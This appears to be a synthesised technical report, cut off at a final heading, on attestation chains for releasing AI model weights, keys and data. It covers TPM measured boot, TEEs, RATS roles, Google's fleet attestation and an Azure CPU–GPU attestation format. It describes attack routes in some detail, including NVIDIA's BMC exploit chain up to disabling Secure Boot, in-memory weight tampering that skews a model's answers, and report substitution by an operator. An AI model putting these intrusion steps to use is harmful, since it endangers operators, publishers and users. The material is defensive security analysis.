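# Chains of evidence in AI systems: who checks hardware, firmware, runtime, model and integration before releasing weights, keys or data

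## The layers, the evidence and the parties who rely on it

An AI system is a stack of parts from different suppliers. One company makes the processors, another writes the firmware that starts them, and others supply the operating system, the model, and the software that connects the model to documents and tools. Many of these parts can produce evidence, meaning signed statements about their own state or origin that someone else can check. A chain of evidence joins these statements so that a party can decide whether to release weights, keys or data to a machine it does not control.

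A hospital wants a commercial language model to summarise patient records. The records are not allowed to leave the building, so the hospital puts a server in its own machine room. The model publisher (the organisation that owns the weights, the numbers a model learns in training) sends the weights in encrypted form. Before sending the decryption key, the publisher needs to know whether the hospital's administrators, or malware on the server, could copy the weights once the server has decrypted them. The hospital needs to know that the file is the model it paid for, and that the software around the model will not send patient records to the publisher or anyone else. A contractor that assembled the system would need to know the same things about a dozen components it did not write.

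Microsoft's September 2026 blog post *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* covers this kind of deployment. "Edge AI" means running a model on or near the device that produces the data. Microsoft names six layers that evidence comes from: hardware, firmware, runtime, model, integration and customer. It also names three relying parties, who act on the verdict. Customers want to contain what the model does, publishers want to protect their models, and integrators, who assemble models and software into a working system, want to check their supply chain. Microsoft does not define the layers, so the working definitions below are this report's.

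| Layer | Working definition | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Processors, accelerators and security chips, with the keys inside them | A manufacturer's certificate for a key that never leaves the chip |
| Firmware | Code that starts the machine and its devices before any operating system runs | Hashes of the startup code, signed by a security chip |
| Runtime | The operating system or virtual machine, the drivers, and the program that runs the model | A signed report with the hash of the virtual machine's starting image |
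| Model | The files that hold the weights and architecture | A hash of the weights that matches a list the publisher signed |
| Integration | What the integrator puts around the model: prompt templates, tool descriptions, document indexes | A hash of the approved prompt template |
| Customer | The customer's own data, credentials, policies and premises | A certificate that the customer issues only to machines it owns |

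The borders between the layers are partly a matter of convention. A graphics driver, for example, could count as either firmware or runtime. Their order matters more. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, states that "security is only as strong as the layers below it". A corrupt operating system can misreport everything that runs on top of it, so checking starts at the hardware.

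### Trusted execution environments

On an ordinary server, an administrator can read anything in memory, including decrypted weights. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's owner and operating system. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines a TEE as an environment in which outsiders cannot view or change the data in use, or change the code.

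*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes how a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects data. The data stays encrypted in ordinary memory. The processor decrypts it on the way in, using a key that no other software can reach, works on it in isolation, and encrypts it again on the way out. In the older form of TEE, which Intel's SGX made popular, a developer splits a program and puts only the sensitive part inside. In the newer form, the confidential virtual machine, a whole virtual machine runs inside the TEE with its memory encrypted so that the host can't read it. AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA work this way. Existing programs run in confidential virtual machines unchanged, which is much of the appeal, but the protected area then contains an entire operating system. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*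 (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) points out that Linux in a confidential virtual machine is just as vulnerable to malicious input as Linux anywhere else.

A TEE has to receive its secrets after startup, because the host loads the program from an unencrypted image and anyone who has the image can read its contents. The secrets should arrive only after someone has checked what started. In this step, called key release, the owner of a secret hands over a decryption key once the evidence has passed a stated policy.

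Sources disagree about how much protection this gives against the machine's owner. The Confidential Computing Consortium says a TEE should address simple physical attacks, such as intercepting traffic on the memory bus, and excludes only long or invasive ones. ANSSI reports that hardware vendors exclude all physical attacks, and concludes that the technology cannot protect data against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. ANSSI still recommends confidential virtual machines as an extra layer of defence. This uncertainty is a concern for the publisher in the hospital example, because the hospital's staff can open the server's case at any time.

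### Measured boot

The publisher cannot see the server, so it depends on the server's report of what it is running. Measured boot is the standard way to make this report hard to fake.

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code or configuration, recorded before that code runs. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. Change one character of the file and the number comes out completely different. The measurements go into a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component that holds signing keys and a set of registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the boot registers. It can only "extend" a register, as Osborn and Challener (2013) explain, and the TPM then computes

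new register = hash(old register, measurement of next component)

where the comma means that the two values are joined end to end before hashing. Suppose the register starts at zero, R0 = 0, and the server boots in three steps.

1. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, giving M1. The TPM sets R1 = hash(R0, M1), and only then does the bootloader start.
2. The bootloader hashes the operating system kernel, giving M2. The TPM sets R2 = hash(R1, M2), and the kernel starts.
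3. The kernel hashes the program that will run the model, giving M3. The TPM sets R3 = hash(R2, M3), and the program starts.

If an attacker replaces the bootloader, the read-only code hashes the replacement before running it, so R1 is already wrong when the attacker's code takes control. The false bootloader can load a doctored kernel and submit the approved kernel's hash instead of the doctored kernel's, but the TPM combines that hash with the wrong R1, so R2 and R3 are also wrong. The attacker cannot erase the first entry either, because extending is the only operation that changes the value, as *Measured Boot Design*, from the open-source firmware project Trusted Firmware-A, notes.

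As a simplified example, suppose that instead of hashing, the system multiplies the old register value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. The approved bootloader has a measurement of 12, and the attacker's version has a measurement of 13.

| Component | Measurement | Register, approved boot | Register, altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0 | 0 |
| Bootloader | 12 (altered: 13) | 12 | 13 |
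| Kernel | 45 | 29 | 36 |
| Model-running program | 30 | 33 | 82 |

A difference of 1 at the start changes the final register value from 33 to 82. A real hash is necessary because an attacker can easily cancel that change under the toy rule. Submitting 81 instead of 30 in the last row gives 7 × 36 + 81 = 333, which returns the register to 33. With a hash function such as SHA-256, finding the compensating value would take on the order of 2^256 guesses.

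The TPM signs the final value, and a verifier (the service or program that checks the evidence) compares it with a reference value, the measurement that approved components should produce. This single value combines many measurements. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* includes a boot log from an Ubuntu machine that lists 136 measurements that went into the registers. If a routine update changes one of them, the final value no longer matches, and it doesn't show which component changed. Intel's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) event logs* (2024) describes the usual remedy. The machine sends the full list of measurements along with the signed registers, and the verifier repeats the calculation. If the result equals the signed value, the list is genuine, and the verifier can check individual entries, such as whether the machine accepts only signed boot software.

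Measured boot cannot describe a machine's state after startup. Thomas and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of current practice, since a server may run for months between restarts and an attacker can get in at any point. TEE reports have a similar gap. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) describes them as snapshots of the initial configuration, which stay the same if someone swaps the model weights after the measurement. ANSSI adds that a confidential virtual machine can receive unmeasured memory pages after startup. The code in the first, measured pages therefore has to check everything it loads later.

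### Who checks, and how the verdict travels

Attestation is the process in which a running system sends a remote party a report of its measured state, signed by a key rooted in hardware. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gave the participants names that most of the field has adopted. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it in January 2023 as RFC 9334. It prescribes no message format, and its official status is "informational", although people often call it a standard.

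In the hospital case the server is the attester, which produces the evidence. The verifier appraises that evidence and issues an attestation result, a signed verdict that others can use in place of the raw measurements. The relying party is the publisher's key service, which acts on the verdict. Two further roles supply what the verifier needs. An endorser, typically the chip's manufacturer, vouches that the device measures and signs honestly, for example with a certificate for the key inside it. A reference value provider states what the measurements ought to be. A real server would need several of these, because the firmware maker knows the right hash for the firmware and only the integrator knows the right hash for the program it compiled last week. (It would need several attesters as well, since the processor and the accelerators each report on themselves.)

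One organisation can fill more than one role, and a publisher could well run its own verifier. Even then, the verifier and the relying party make separate decisions, each under its own policy. The verifier decides whether the evidence is good, and the relying party then decides what a good result entitles the attester to. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only the healthy laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. Similarly, a publisher should not release the key to a healthy server that a stranger controls.

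The verifier's result can reach the publisher in two ways. In the "passport" model, the hospital's server sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and presents that result to the publisher, as a traveller shows a passport without the papers behind it. The server can keep the result and show it to several relying parties. In the "background-check" model, the server sends its evidence to the publisher's key service, which forwards it unread to the verifier and receives the result itself, as an employer does when it calls an applicant's former employer. Evidence can reveal a lot about a machine, including which outdated firmware it might be running, and in this model the relying party holds that evidence. In the passport model only the verifier sees the evidence, but the relying party has to check how old the result is.

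The age of evidence matters because an attacker could record a good report and replay it after tampering with the machine. The common defence is a nonce, a fresh random number that the checking party sends and that the signed evidence must include. A matching nonce proves that the evidence was signed after the checking party sent the number, but the measurements themselves may be older, and boot measurements usually are. Signed timestamps are an alternative if the attester has a trustworthy clock, which many TEEs lack.

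Attestation still requires trust. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that attestation shifts that trust to the hardware vendor's endorsements and the verifier's independence. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body responsible for the TPM specification, insists in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that the verifier must have something to grant or withhold, because results that go into an unread log have no effect on security.

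### Attestation and provenance

The evidence discussed so far concerns the machine. The files it loads need a separate kind of evidence, called provenance, which records who made an artifact such as a model file, from what inputs and by what build process. SLSA, a framework of security levels for software supply chains, describes provenance as verifiable information about where, when and how something was produced. Microsoft says the policy should require both attestation, to check whether the runtime is acceptable, and provenance, to check whether the component is.

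Suppose the hospital relies on attestation alone, and a third party between the publisher and the hospital replaces the weights with a version that gives wrong advice about one drug. The attestation can still pass. The server boots approved firmware and an approved virtual machine, and the program that runs the model is usually a general-purpose loader, so its hash is the same whichever weights it opens.

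Checking provenance alone verifies the weights but not the environment that runs them. The weights can have a valid signature from the publisher and the correct hash while the server runs the loader outside any TEE. An administrator could then copy the memory and take the weights and a day's patient records.

Closing both gaps requires a binding, a cryptographic link showing that separate pieces of evidence belong to the same system. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a proposal for public funding agencies, the processor's signed report covers the model weights and the prompt template as well as the program. An independent verifier compares the report with a manifest of approved hashes. The agency signs this manifest and enters it in a public log when it adopts its policy, so it cannot later change what counts as approved unnoticed. *Separating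 Intelligence from Inference* (2026) extends the checks to individual responses. An auditor checks the TPM's certificate, the signature on its report, the boot registers and the hash of the weights, then hashes the response text to check that it matches the one on record.

Provenance identifies a model but is little evidence that the model is safe. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends signing and recording weights so that platforms can tell which version they run, but it also warns that backdoors in third-party model files are hard to find and even harder to remove. A signed model with a backdoor that its publisher never noticed will pass every check described here. The signature is also only as trustworthy as the environment where the model was signed. Microsoft would therefore require evidence from the build system, as from any other runtime,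 and follow the chain back to hardware that the verifier accepts.

### Three parties who do not trust each other

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains why the parties need this evidence. Running a large model requires the weights and the user's input to be unencrypted in the same place, because methods that compute on encrypted data are too slow. The weights and the input often belong to different parties, and a third party may own the machine.

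The paper distinguishes a model owner, a data owner and a service provider, which correspond roughly to the publisher, the customer and the platform operator (whoever runs the physical machines). The model owner wants to keep the weights and architecture from the other two, and the data owner wants the same for its inputs and outputs. The service provider wants to be able to show that it can see neither the model nor the data. Under the threat model, each party therefore treats the others as potential attackers.

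In a cloud data centre, the publisher and the customer both worry about the operator, which also knows much more than they do. The operator chose the vendors and installed the machines, and the Trusted Computing Group observes that customers have little view of any of this. In the hospital's machine room, the customer is also the platform operator. The publisher therefore faces one organisation that holds both the data and the hardware, while the hospital's remaining worry is the software that came with the model. Microsoft's list reflects this shift by including customers mainly as the party that has to contain the model's behaviour. It also adds the integrator, who is not one of the paper's three parties.

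The publisher and the hospital need different assurances from the same report. The publisher wants to know whether the running program could leak its weights, and the hospital whether it could leak its records. A matching hash confirms which program is running, but someone must examine the code to establish what it could leak. If the publisher compiles the program, the hospital cannot rule out a hidden function that sends its data out, and if the operator compiles it, the publisher has the same doubt about its weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest opening the source code to all the parties and using a reproducible build, which yields an identical file every time. Each party can then compile the program and check that its hash matches the one in the attestation.

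## Google's data-centre machines: firmware evidence for the operator

In a cloud data centre, the platform operator decides whether a server may join the fleet before the server holds any publisher's weights or customer's records. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines*, last updated in May 2024, describes how the company makes this decision. Google's job scheduler, which assigns work to machines, gives a server no jobs or user data until the server has proved that it started the intended firmware and software.

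### A root of trust for each processor

Measured boot follows one chain of code on one processor, but a modern server contains several processors that boot separately. A SmartNIC, for example, is a network card with its own processor and firmware. If only the main processor took measurements, an attacker could replace the card's firmware without changing the server's report, even though the card handles the data going in and out.

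Google therefore uses several roots of trust for measurement (RTMs) in one machine. An RTM records what a processor boots, then signs that record. In Google's example, one RTM covers the main processor and another covers a SmartNIC in an expansion slot. Each RTM should measure the first mutable code (code that can be changed after manufacture) that runs on its processor. From there, measured boot proceeds as usual.

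An RTM also runs firmware, which can have bugs, and a compromised RTM could sign false reports. Google therefore makes each signature traceable to the RTM firmware that produced it, following a pattern from the DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) specification. The manufacturer certifies a device key pair, which is unique to the device. The device key certifies a second pair, the alias key, which is specific to that hardware and the exact firmware image on it. The alias key signs the measurements. Its certificate chain leads back to the manufacturer and contains the RTM's serial number and a hash of its firmware.

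If an attacker exploits a bug in version 1 of the RTM firmware and steals the alias key, they can sign any measurements they like, but the key's certificate still identifies the firmware as version 1. Google can recover without replacing the chip by installing version 2, which gives the RTM a new alias key, and having the verifier reject version 1. This fails if the bug also exposed the device key, because the attacker could then falsely certify a key as belonging to version 2.

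### Tying the reports to one machine

An attacker with a compromised network card could pass on a genuine report from a healthy card of the same model in another server, and its certificates would still lead to the right manufacturer. Google prevents this with a signed policy for each machine. When technicians assemble or repair a server, Google's control plane (the software that manages the fleet) records which RTMs the server should contain and what software should run there, then signs the result.

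| Entry in the policy | What the verifier can reject |
|---|---|
| Root certificate for each RTM | A report from a counterfeit chip |
| Unique hardware identity of each RTM | A genuine report from another machine's component |
| Expected RTM firmware | A report from an RTM whose firmware has a known flaw |
| Expected measurements for each boot stage | A processor that started altered or outdated code |
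| Revocation serial number | An old policy that someone has put back |

This policy links the reports. The RTMs do not attest to each other, so the only proof that they belong together is Google's signed list, which depends on Google's inventory. If an insider registered a malicious card as a legitimate replacement part, the machine could pass.

Google stores each machine's policy on the machine itself, so the scheduler avoids a database query that could fail. The machine can't edit the policy without breaking Google's signature, but it could still present an outdated policy that allows old firmware. Verifiers therefore keep a local list of revoked policies, which Google updates in the background. For a short time after Google revokes a policy, a verifier that hasn't received the latest list will still accept it.

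The check itself has four steps.

1. The verifier fetches the policy from the machine, then checks the signature and the revocation list.
2. It sends a challenge with a nonce to every RTM.
3. A component such as the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that administers the server, delivers the challenges and collects the signed answers.
4. The verifier checks each signature and nonce, then compares the identities and measurements with the policy.

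The BMC needs no special trust here because it can't forge an answer without an RTM's key. If it loses or delays an answer, the machine fails the check.

### When a machine fails

A machine that passes receives short-lived credentials, which its jobs need to make meaningful use of networked services. If a machine fails, it gets no customer jobs, and Google's repair system receives an alert and automatically tries to reinstall the machine's software. If that doesn't help, Google either reverts to the previous software or releases a corrected version. The machine stays out of service until it passes.

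Google attributes most attestation failures to bugs in software rollouts rather than to attacks. When failures start to rise, it therefore stops the rollout automatically and alerts its engineers.

False alarms are especially expensive with AI hardware. The Trusted Computing Group notes that an AI supercomputer may have hundreds of racks and thousands of accelerator chips, with almost no spare capacity. Widespread failures can leave the whole system idle, and one bad signal can lead an operator to reject hardware worth millions. The group wants attestation to become so reliable that nearly every failure reflects a real problem. Until then, an operator has a financial reason to relax its policy when too many machines fail, and a customer who never sees the policy would not know it had changed.

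### What an attacker can do from the management controller

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is one reason to check firmware closely. Administrators use it to monitor a server, change its startup settings and install firmware, in some cases while the server is switched off. It runs independently of the operating system, and security monitoring often doesn't cover it. AI servers such as NVIDIA's DGX H100 have one too.

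NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's offensive security team examined a BMC firmware package common in data centres. The team had no source code, so it reverse-engineered a firmware image. It found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits.

One attack began at the login, where the firmware compared usernames character by character and stopped at the first mismatch, so the response time revealed how much of a guess was right. Once the team had a valid username, a flaw known since 2013 leaked a hash of the password, which an attacker can try to crack offline with ordinary word lists. After logging in, the team found an undocumented interface for reading and writing the memory of a program on the BMC, and used it to switch on a hidden download feature. Together with another bug, this feature gave access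 to the BMC's password file. A separate bug in the login code let the team run its own code without logging in at all. The firmware also lacked protections long standard elsewhere, such as loading programs at unpredictable memory addresses.

The team then used the BMC's remote keyboard and screen to change the server's startup parameters and obtain a command line on the host operating system without a password. Secure Boot, which allows only signed software to start, was off on this machine. Turning it on might not have helped, because the BMC could also write directly to the chip that stores the host's firmware settings. The team confirmed that it could disable Secure Boot this way.

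American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies the firmware to much of the industry, has since issued patches. NVIDIA advises data centres to put BMCs on an isolated network, update them quickly, log firmware and settings changes, and ask suppliers how they build and test the code. The findings are credible partly because they are awkward for NVIDIA, whose own customers needed the fixes.

Attestation like Google's would catch some of these attacks. Disabling Secure Boot should change the measurements at the next start if the boot chain measures that setting. Attestation would reveal a backdoor in the BMC's own firmware only if an RTM also measured the BMC. It would not detect an intruder who gets a command line after startup and changes nothing that the machine measures.

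### Changing a model after it has loaded

An intruder with that much access can alter the model, because loaded weights are numbers in memory. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers flipped a single bit in GPU memory and cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Users would notice a failure that large, so a careful attacker would change only certain answers and leave the model otherwise working.

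The security company Eclypsium demonstrated this quieter kind of attack in October 2026. According to its *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), Eclypsium worked with NVIDIA, and the compromise was not visible to traditional security controls. A news report from Taipei, 何's *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (2026), gives two examples. The researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. An altered model also told a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Such an attack takes less than a minute, and users see no sign of it.

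In International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), Eclypsium describes an "integrity gap" between the file that someone checked and the state in memory that produces the answers. Weights, system prompts and adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model) are exposed once they are in host or GPU memory. In *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, Geller (2026) identifies the host machine, including its operating system, kernel and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. He also relays Eclypsium's warning that a small change could make a coding model choose an unsafe software library or weaken its certificate checks.

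The attack requires a component that already has high privileges on the machine, so the demonstration is stronger evidence of what an intruder could do to a model than of how easily one could get in. NVIDIA's BMC study is better evidence on ease of entry because it documents a full route from a login screen to the host. NVIDIA disputes how exposed well-configured systems are. 何 writes that the company's spokesperson told reporters the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. Eclypsium replies that the problem extends beyond NVIDIA's hardware, and two independent hardware security experts endorsed its findings.

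Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI cloud providers a platform for checking GPUs, servers and management controllers. In December 2025 it joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups. It had earlier warned, in a text that also promoted the platform, that a backdoor in the BMC of a DGX server could control the language models running there.

The checks the company sells address only part of the attack. Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes comparing a machine's firmware with a database of more than 15 million known good images, without using GPU time or interrupting training. This could expose a doctored BMC image but would not by itself expose changed weights, because an intruder with a stolen BMC password could alter the weights without changing any firmware image. The operator needs memory that the host cannot write to, or a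 way to recheck the weights after they load, to guard against that intruder.

### How much of this evidence reaches a customer

In Google's design, the evidence goes to Google's own systems. The scheduler acts when a server passes, and the repair system acts when one fails. A customer whose virtual machine runs on a server can infer that the server passed only by trusting Google to apply its own policy.

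Some of the operator's evidence would be hard for an outsider to use. The Trusted Computing Group lists what an operator checks before reaching a verdict on a device, such as whether it moved through the supply chain as expected, arrived in the right data centre and runs code from an approved repository. The group suggests giving customers only a small subset of this evidence: confirmation that the device comes from a trusted vendor, its serial number, and proof that it runs the intended software version. Customers can check the vendor's certificates themselves.

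The subset gives customers more assurance when the chip maker and the cloud operator are different companies, since the two would have to collude to deceive a customer about the hardware. Cloud providers increasingly make their own chips, which removes that safeguard. In that case, the serial number mainly assures customers that they got the machine they were promised.

The software version has a similar weakness, since the customer has not examined the firmware behind the hash. If a government forced the operator to install a malicious build, the hash would still match. The Trusted Computing Group proposes having one auditor review the firmware on behalf of all customers, or publishing the firmware and recording each release in a public log. Even if nobody reads the published code, the operator can no longer install a secret version and hide it.

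A confidential virtual machine gives customers evidence that does not depend on the operator's word, but that evidence covers much less firmware. Reports from AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX include the virtual firmware, which is the startup code in the virtual machine's image. They also identify the versions of the processor's microcode and of the security firmware that enforces the isolation, but they omit the rest of the server's firmware.

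| Code | Where the evidence appears | Who can normally check it |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware, processor microcode and security firmware | The confidential virtual machine's report | Customer and operator |
| GPU firmware | A separate report from the GPU | Customer and operator |
| GPU driver | The virtual machine's measurements, if they extend to the driver | Customer and operator |
| Host startup firmware (BIOS), BMC and network card | The operator's machine attestation, where an RTM covers them | Operator |

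The designers deliberately left the host's firmware out of the report. If the processor keeps the virtual machine's memory encrypted and isolated, a corrupt BIOS or BMC can switch the server off but should not be able to read or change the weights. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a malicious host may still learn or influence what happens inside the virtual machine through side channels, indirect traces such as timing. Customers who worry about this depend on the host's defences again, so they need evidence about the firmware that the report omits. Physical attacks, covered later, are another exception.

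NVIDIA's GPU attestation does not directly check the driver, which runs on the main processor, according to an answer on NVIDIA's developer forum in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The GPU signs measurements of the firmware stored on the card, of its fuses (permanent hardware settings) and of further firmware that the driver loads onto it. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* could suggest that the GPU's report also covers the driver, because it lists a driver version and a set of driver measurements among the results. The evidence from the processor's side has to cover the driver, or an attacker could use a doctored one with a GPU that passes every check.

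NVIDIA documents attestation for its network cards separately. The cards have their own roots of trust, and a public service supplies the certificates. These certificates are useful only to someone who can also get a report from the card, and a tenant in a virtual machine usually has no direct access to the card.

In 2025, the security firm CENSUS Labs tested what a customer could verify on Google's cloud, using confidential virtual machines on Intel processors with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. It checked the processor with Intel's attestation service and the GPU with NVIDIA's, along with open-source tools. Because both services belong to the chip makers, these checks are separate from the machine attestation that Google runs for itself.

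The same division applies in the hospital's machine room, where the hospital controls the BMC. The hospital could attest every processor as Google does, but the publisher would then rely on an inventory and a policy that the hospital wrote. Before releasing its weights, the publisher would do better to require reports signed by keys that the processor and GPU makers certified.

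## Azure: combining CPU and GPU evidence into one verdict

A publisher that asks for reports certified by the chip makers receives at least two, because Intel certifies the processor's report and NVIDIA certifies the GPU's. The reports have different formats, and different services check them. In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (2026), Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA define a single signed result that covers both. Their format is for a confidential virtual machine that runs on Intel TDX in Microsoft Azure with one or more NVIDIA GPUs.

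The format is still a draft, and its latest version is 02, from July 2026. Kostal and colleagues submitted it to the IETF as individuals, and no working group has adopted it. It also doesn't fit all of Azure's confidential GPU machines. The existing H100 machines have AMD processors, so they would need a counterpart to the Intel claims.

### Three parts and an overall status

The result has a separate entry for each component that a verifier has appraised.

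| Entry | What it describes | Claims that matter most to a publisher |
|---|---|---|
| `tdx` | The Intel processor and the isolated virtual machine | Hash of the machine's initial contents, registers extended during startup, debug mode, patch status |
| `cvm_guest` | The operating system inside the virtual machine | Secure Boot, kernel debugging, permission to run test-signed code, temporary key |
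| `gpu_0` and so on | Each GPU, as NVIDIA's verifier judged it | Signature and certificates, nonce, firmware measurements that match reference values, purpose of the report |

Overlooking a single claim, such as TDX's debug flag, could expose a publisher's weights to the operator, because the host can read the virtual machine's private memory in debug mode. The GPU's "purpose" claim lets a publisher reject a result that a verifier issued for fleet maintenance, since a GPU can also report to the operator's management systems.

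Each entry has a status. Fossati, Voit and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Results*, define the general format that the Azure draft extends, and it has four levels. "Affirming" is a pass, "warning" signals a problem such as a known vulnerability, and "contraindicated" means that the verifier found something seriously wrong, such as unauthorised code in memory. "None" means that the verifier makes no claim. The overall status can't be better than the worst entry:

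overall status ≤ min(processor, guest, GPU 0, GPU 1, …)

An "affirming" status means that the component satisfied the verifier's policy, which may be more lenient than the publisher's. In Kostal and colleagues' sample result, the processor's patch status is "OutOfDate" because of two Intel security advisories, yet both the processor and the whole machine get "affirming". The verifier also passed the GPU without reference values for its fuses and some of its firmware. The sample shows that the format permits these verdicts, but it is a mock-up (it gives one GPU two different model numbers), so it is poor evidence of how a real verifier would judge such a machine.

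A pass can also cover less than a publisher expects. In one of Fossati and colleagues' examples, a confidential workload gets "affirming" although the verifier checked only its identity. The verifier had no reference values for the workload's code, so the relying party has to check the code. A publisher should read the individual entries and require an explicit pass for the code.

### A temporary key for delivering secrets

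Anyone who copies a signed result can present it. If a publisher sent the decryption key for its weights to anyone who presented a valid result, a thief with a copy could get the key. The result therefore includes a temporary public key from the virtual machine.

1. The virtual machine creates a key pair and puts the public key in its evidence.
2. The verifier checks the evidence and copies the public key into the signed result.
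3. The publisher checks the result and encrypts its secret with that public key.
4. The virtual machine decrypts the secret with the private key, which it has kept to itself.

The thief would receive only an encrypted secret. However, the temporary key belongs to the virtual machine, not the GPU. The secret arrives on the processor's side, and the software there passes the weights to the GPU. Intel (2026) explains in the documentation for its Trust Authority verification service that the virtual machine and the GPU exchange keys to set up an encrypted channel, and that the processor's TEE manages what goes through it. If the virtual machine is connected to the wrong GPU, it could send the weights there.

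### Why three valid reports do not prove one machine

Reference values usually describe a product rather than an individual unit. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026) distinguishes between class identifiers, which match every component of a type, and instance identifiers, which match only one. A manufacturer can cover a product family with one list of class-based reference values. When NVIDIA's verifier compares a report with such a list, it can confirm that a genuine GPU with approved firmware signed the report, but not which server the GPU is in.

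A dishonest operator could therefore substitute a report, as an attacker could with the network cards in Google's servers. The operator could give the virtual machine a GPU with its confidential mode switched off, which lets the host read the GPU's memory, and submit the report of a genuine GPU in another server. All three reports would be valid. The processor's entry can identify its physical platform and the GPU's evidence can identify the GPU, but neither includes the other's identity.

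The reports need a binding. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, propose one that uses the nonces. Their framework comes from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and two companies. It requires the GPU's nonce to be a deterministic function of the same inputs as the processor's. Let K be the public key of the encrypted connection to the machine, and let c be the verifier's random challenge. Then

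n_CPU = f(hash(K), c)

n_GPU = g(hash(K), c)

where f and g are fixed functions that the verifier knows. MITRE leaves the choice of functions open. One simple possibility is to hash the same inputs with different labels:

n_CPU = hash("CPU", hash(K), c)

n_GPU = hash("GPU", hash(K), c)

The verifier has K and c, so it can calculate both nonces and compare them with the ones in the reports. The challenge c rules out old reports. Including K also rules out a fresh report that someone requested for a different connection.

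The rule doesn't stop an operator who relays messages live. The operator could forward n_GPU to the genuine GPU in the other server and return its fresh, correctly signed answer. Software inside the virtual machine therefore has to send secrets only through a channel encrypted with keys that the reporting GPU holds. The operator could still relay the whole channel, but the weights would then end up in the genuine GPU's protected memory, where the operator can't read them.

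The publisher can confirm that the virtual machine runs such software only by checking the processor's and guest's evidence, and only if the measurements include the GPU driver. Intel therefore warns that GPU attestation alone is not a complete solution. An attacker who can forge the processor's evidence, as in the TEE.fail attack covered later, could remove this protection.

A second way to bind the reports is to have one component sign for the whole set. In Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad (2026), in *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation*, a root of trust on the server signs a token that contains

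nonce, its own measurements, hash(E1), hash(E2), …, hash(En)

where E1 to En are the reports from the individual devices. The verifier recalculates the hashes, so the program that collects the reports can't alter them unnoticed. The remaining checks resemble Google's: the verifier checks each device's signature and nonce, then compares the devices' identities with a list of what the server should contain.

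Sun and colleagues wrote this profile for platform operators and left attestation by tenants out of scope. They also acknowledge that it doesn't prove which physical slot a device occupies or prevent someone from relaying messages on the server's internal connections. The field has not settled on one method for binding component evidence, which Deshpande's *Challenges of Remote Attestation for Confidential Computing (CC) Workloads* still listed as an open question in February 2026.

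### A worked verdict

In the Azure draft, an optional claim named `ear_all_submods_bound` records the outcome of this check as "true", "false" or "unknown". Kostal and colleagues define the claim in one sentence, as whether all the components are provably bound to each other, and leave the method of proof to the verifier.

Suppose the hospital rents an Azure virtual machine with two GPUs, each running its own copy of a small model. The publisher's key service receives this shortened result:

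```
{
  "ear_status": "affirming",
  "ear_all_submods_bound": "true",
  "submods": {
    "tdx":       { "ear_status": "affirming" },
    "cvm_guest": { "ear_status": "affirming",
                   "temporary_key": "K1" },
    "gpu_0":     { "ear_status": "affirming" },
    "gpu_1":     { "ear_status": "affirming" }
  }
}
```

The publisher's policy has five conditions. The verifier's signature must be valid, the nonce must match, the result must not have expired, the overall status must be "affirming", and the binding claim must be "true". The first three conditions hold in every case below.

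| Case | GPU 1 | Overall status | All bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything passes | affirming | affirming | true | Encrypt the weights' key with K1 and send it |
| GPU 1 has old firmware with a known flaw | warning | warning | true | Withhold the key |
| The verifier can't establish the binding | affirming | affirming | unknown | Withhold the key |

With the old firmware, the publisher could find the cause in GPU 1's entry and ask for an update. The unknown binding is more dangerous because every status in the result is still "affirming". A publisher that checked only the statuses would release the key, possibly to a machine whose second GPU the operator can read.

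Kostal and colleagues expect a relying party to release secrets only when all the components are both trusted and bound. The relying party has to enforce this itself, and it should treat a missing claim as "unknown". Software written for the general format won't do so, because Fossati and colleagues, who define that format, require receivers to ignore any claim they don't recognise and include no claim for binding. The format's optional map shows which component belongs under which, but not whether anyone proved the connection.

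The claim's value is text, not a true-or-false value. In Python and JavaScript, a condition that only tests whether the value is "truthy" accepts any non-empty text, including "false", so the key service has to check that the value is exactly "true".

### Why one verifier is often not enough

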